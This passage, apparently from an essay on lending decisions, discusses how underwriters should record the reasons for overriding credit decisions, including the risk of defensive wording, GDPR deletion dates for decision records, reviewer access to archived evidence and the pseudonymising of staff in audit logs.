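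Writing down reasons may also improve the decision. Smith expects judges who have to write them down to engage more closely with the facts and the law, and he accepts that some will then set stricter conditions. The antibiotic trial supports the idea that asking people for reasons makes them reconsider. The 14 hours are therefore not all time taken away from thinking.

The court's compromise is also useful outside courtrooms. Most people speak at least three times as fast as they type, and software can transcribe what they say. A reason the underwriter dictates is her own, unlike one that a language model drafted for her to accept.

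### Writing for the lawyers

If a court may read the note, the underwriter has a reason to write only "all criteria considered". Some of the phrases that Brown and colleagues collected, such as "risks and benefits discussed", would be useful to a lawyer. The doctors may have written them for legal protection or just because they were short.

A specific note lets a careful underwriter show, eighteen months later, that she read the letter. The lender's lawyers might still prefer vague notes, since a frank one can prove that a refusal was unfair. But an empty file is also hard to defend, as auditors find when they have to show that they did work they never documented. And if an underwriter turned down a parent for being a parent, the applicant has a strong claim to the evidence in the note.

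The lender can reduce defensive writing by asking staff to record facts and documents and to leave out opinions about the applicant's character. It should also promise not to punish an honest override that turns out badly. Some people will still write defensively, and requiring reasons can't prevent that.

### Personal data and deletion dates

Detailed reasons can reveal an applicant's illness, divorce or pregnancy to the many employees who may be able to open the file. The underwriter can often write less without losing the reason. For example, "Income drop temporary, see employer's letter" is enough for a reviewer who can open the letter, and it keeps the cause out of the note.

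But shorter notes make the record depend on the letter, which the lender can't keep forever. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than their purpose requires. Suppose the lender deletes documents after 12 months and notes after seven years. If the borrower stops paying in month 18, the reviewer will find a reason that refers to a deleted letter.

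Three changes would reduce the conflict:

- The lender sets one deletion date for the whole trail of a decision, based on how long somebody can still dispute it, so that the parts expire together.
- A complaint suspends deletion for that case. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that an organisation needs for legal claims.
- The software leaves a marker that gives the date and the rule under which it deleted a document, so that a reviewer doesn't mistake a planned deletion for a failure.

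Keeping everything for seven years would make reconstruction easiest, but a single breach could expose seven years of payslips and medical letters. Refused applicants have no ongoing loan to justify keeping their records that long, yet they may be the most likely to complain. The lender has to choose how long to keep records and accept that it can't answer complaints about older decisions.

Access controls cause a similar problem. If only the underwriter's team may open employers' letters, an outside reader will mark the evidence as "impossible" even though it is in the archive. Giving the reader temporary access to the sampled cases solves this, provided the system logs every file the reader opens.

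Staff need protection as well, because the log that shows whether the underwriter opened the letter also shows how long she spent at lunch. The lender can replace her name with a code and keep the key separately. Her approval limit on that day should stay in the record, so a reader can check her authority without learning who she is.
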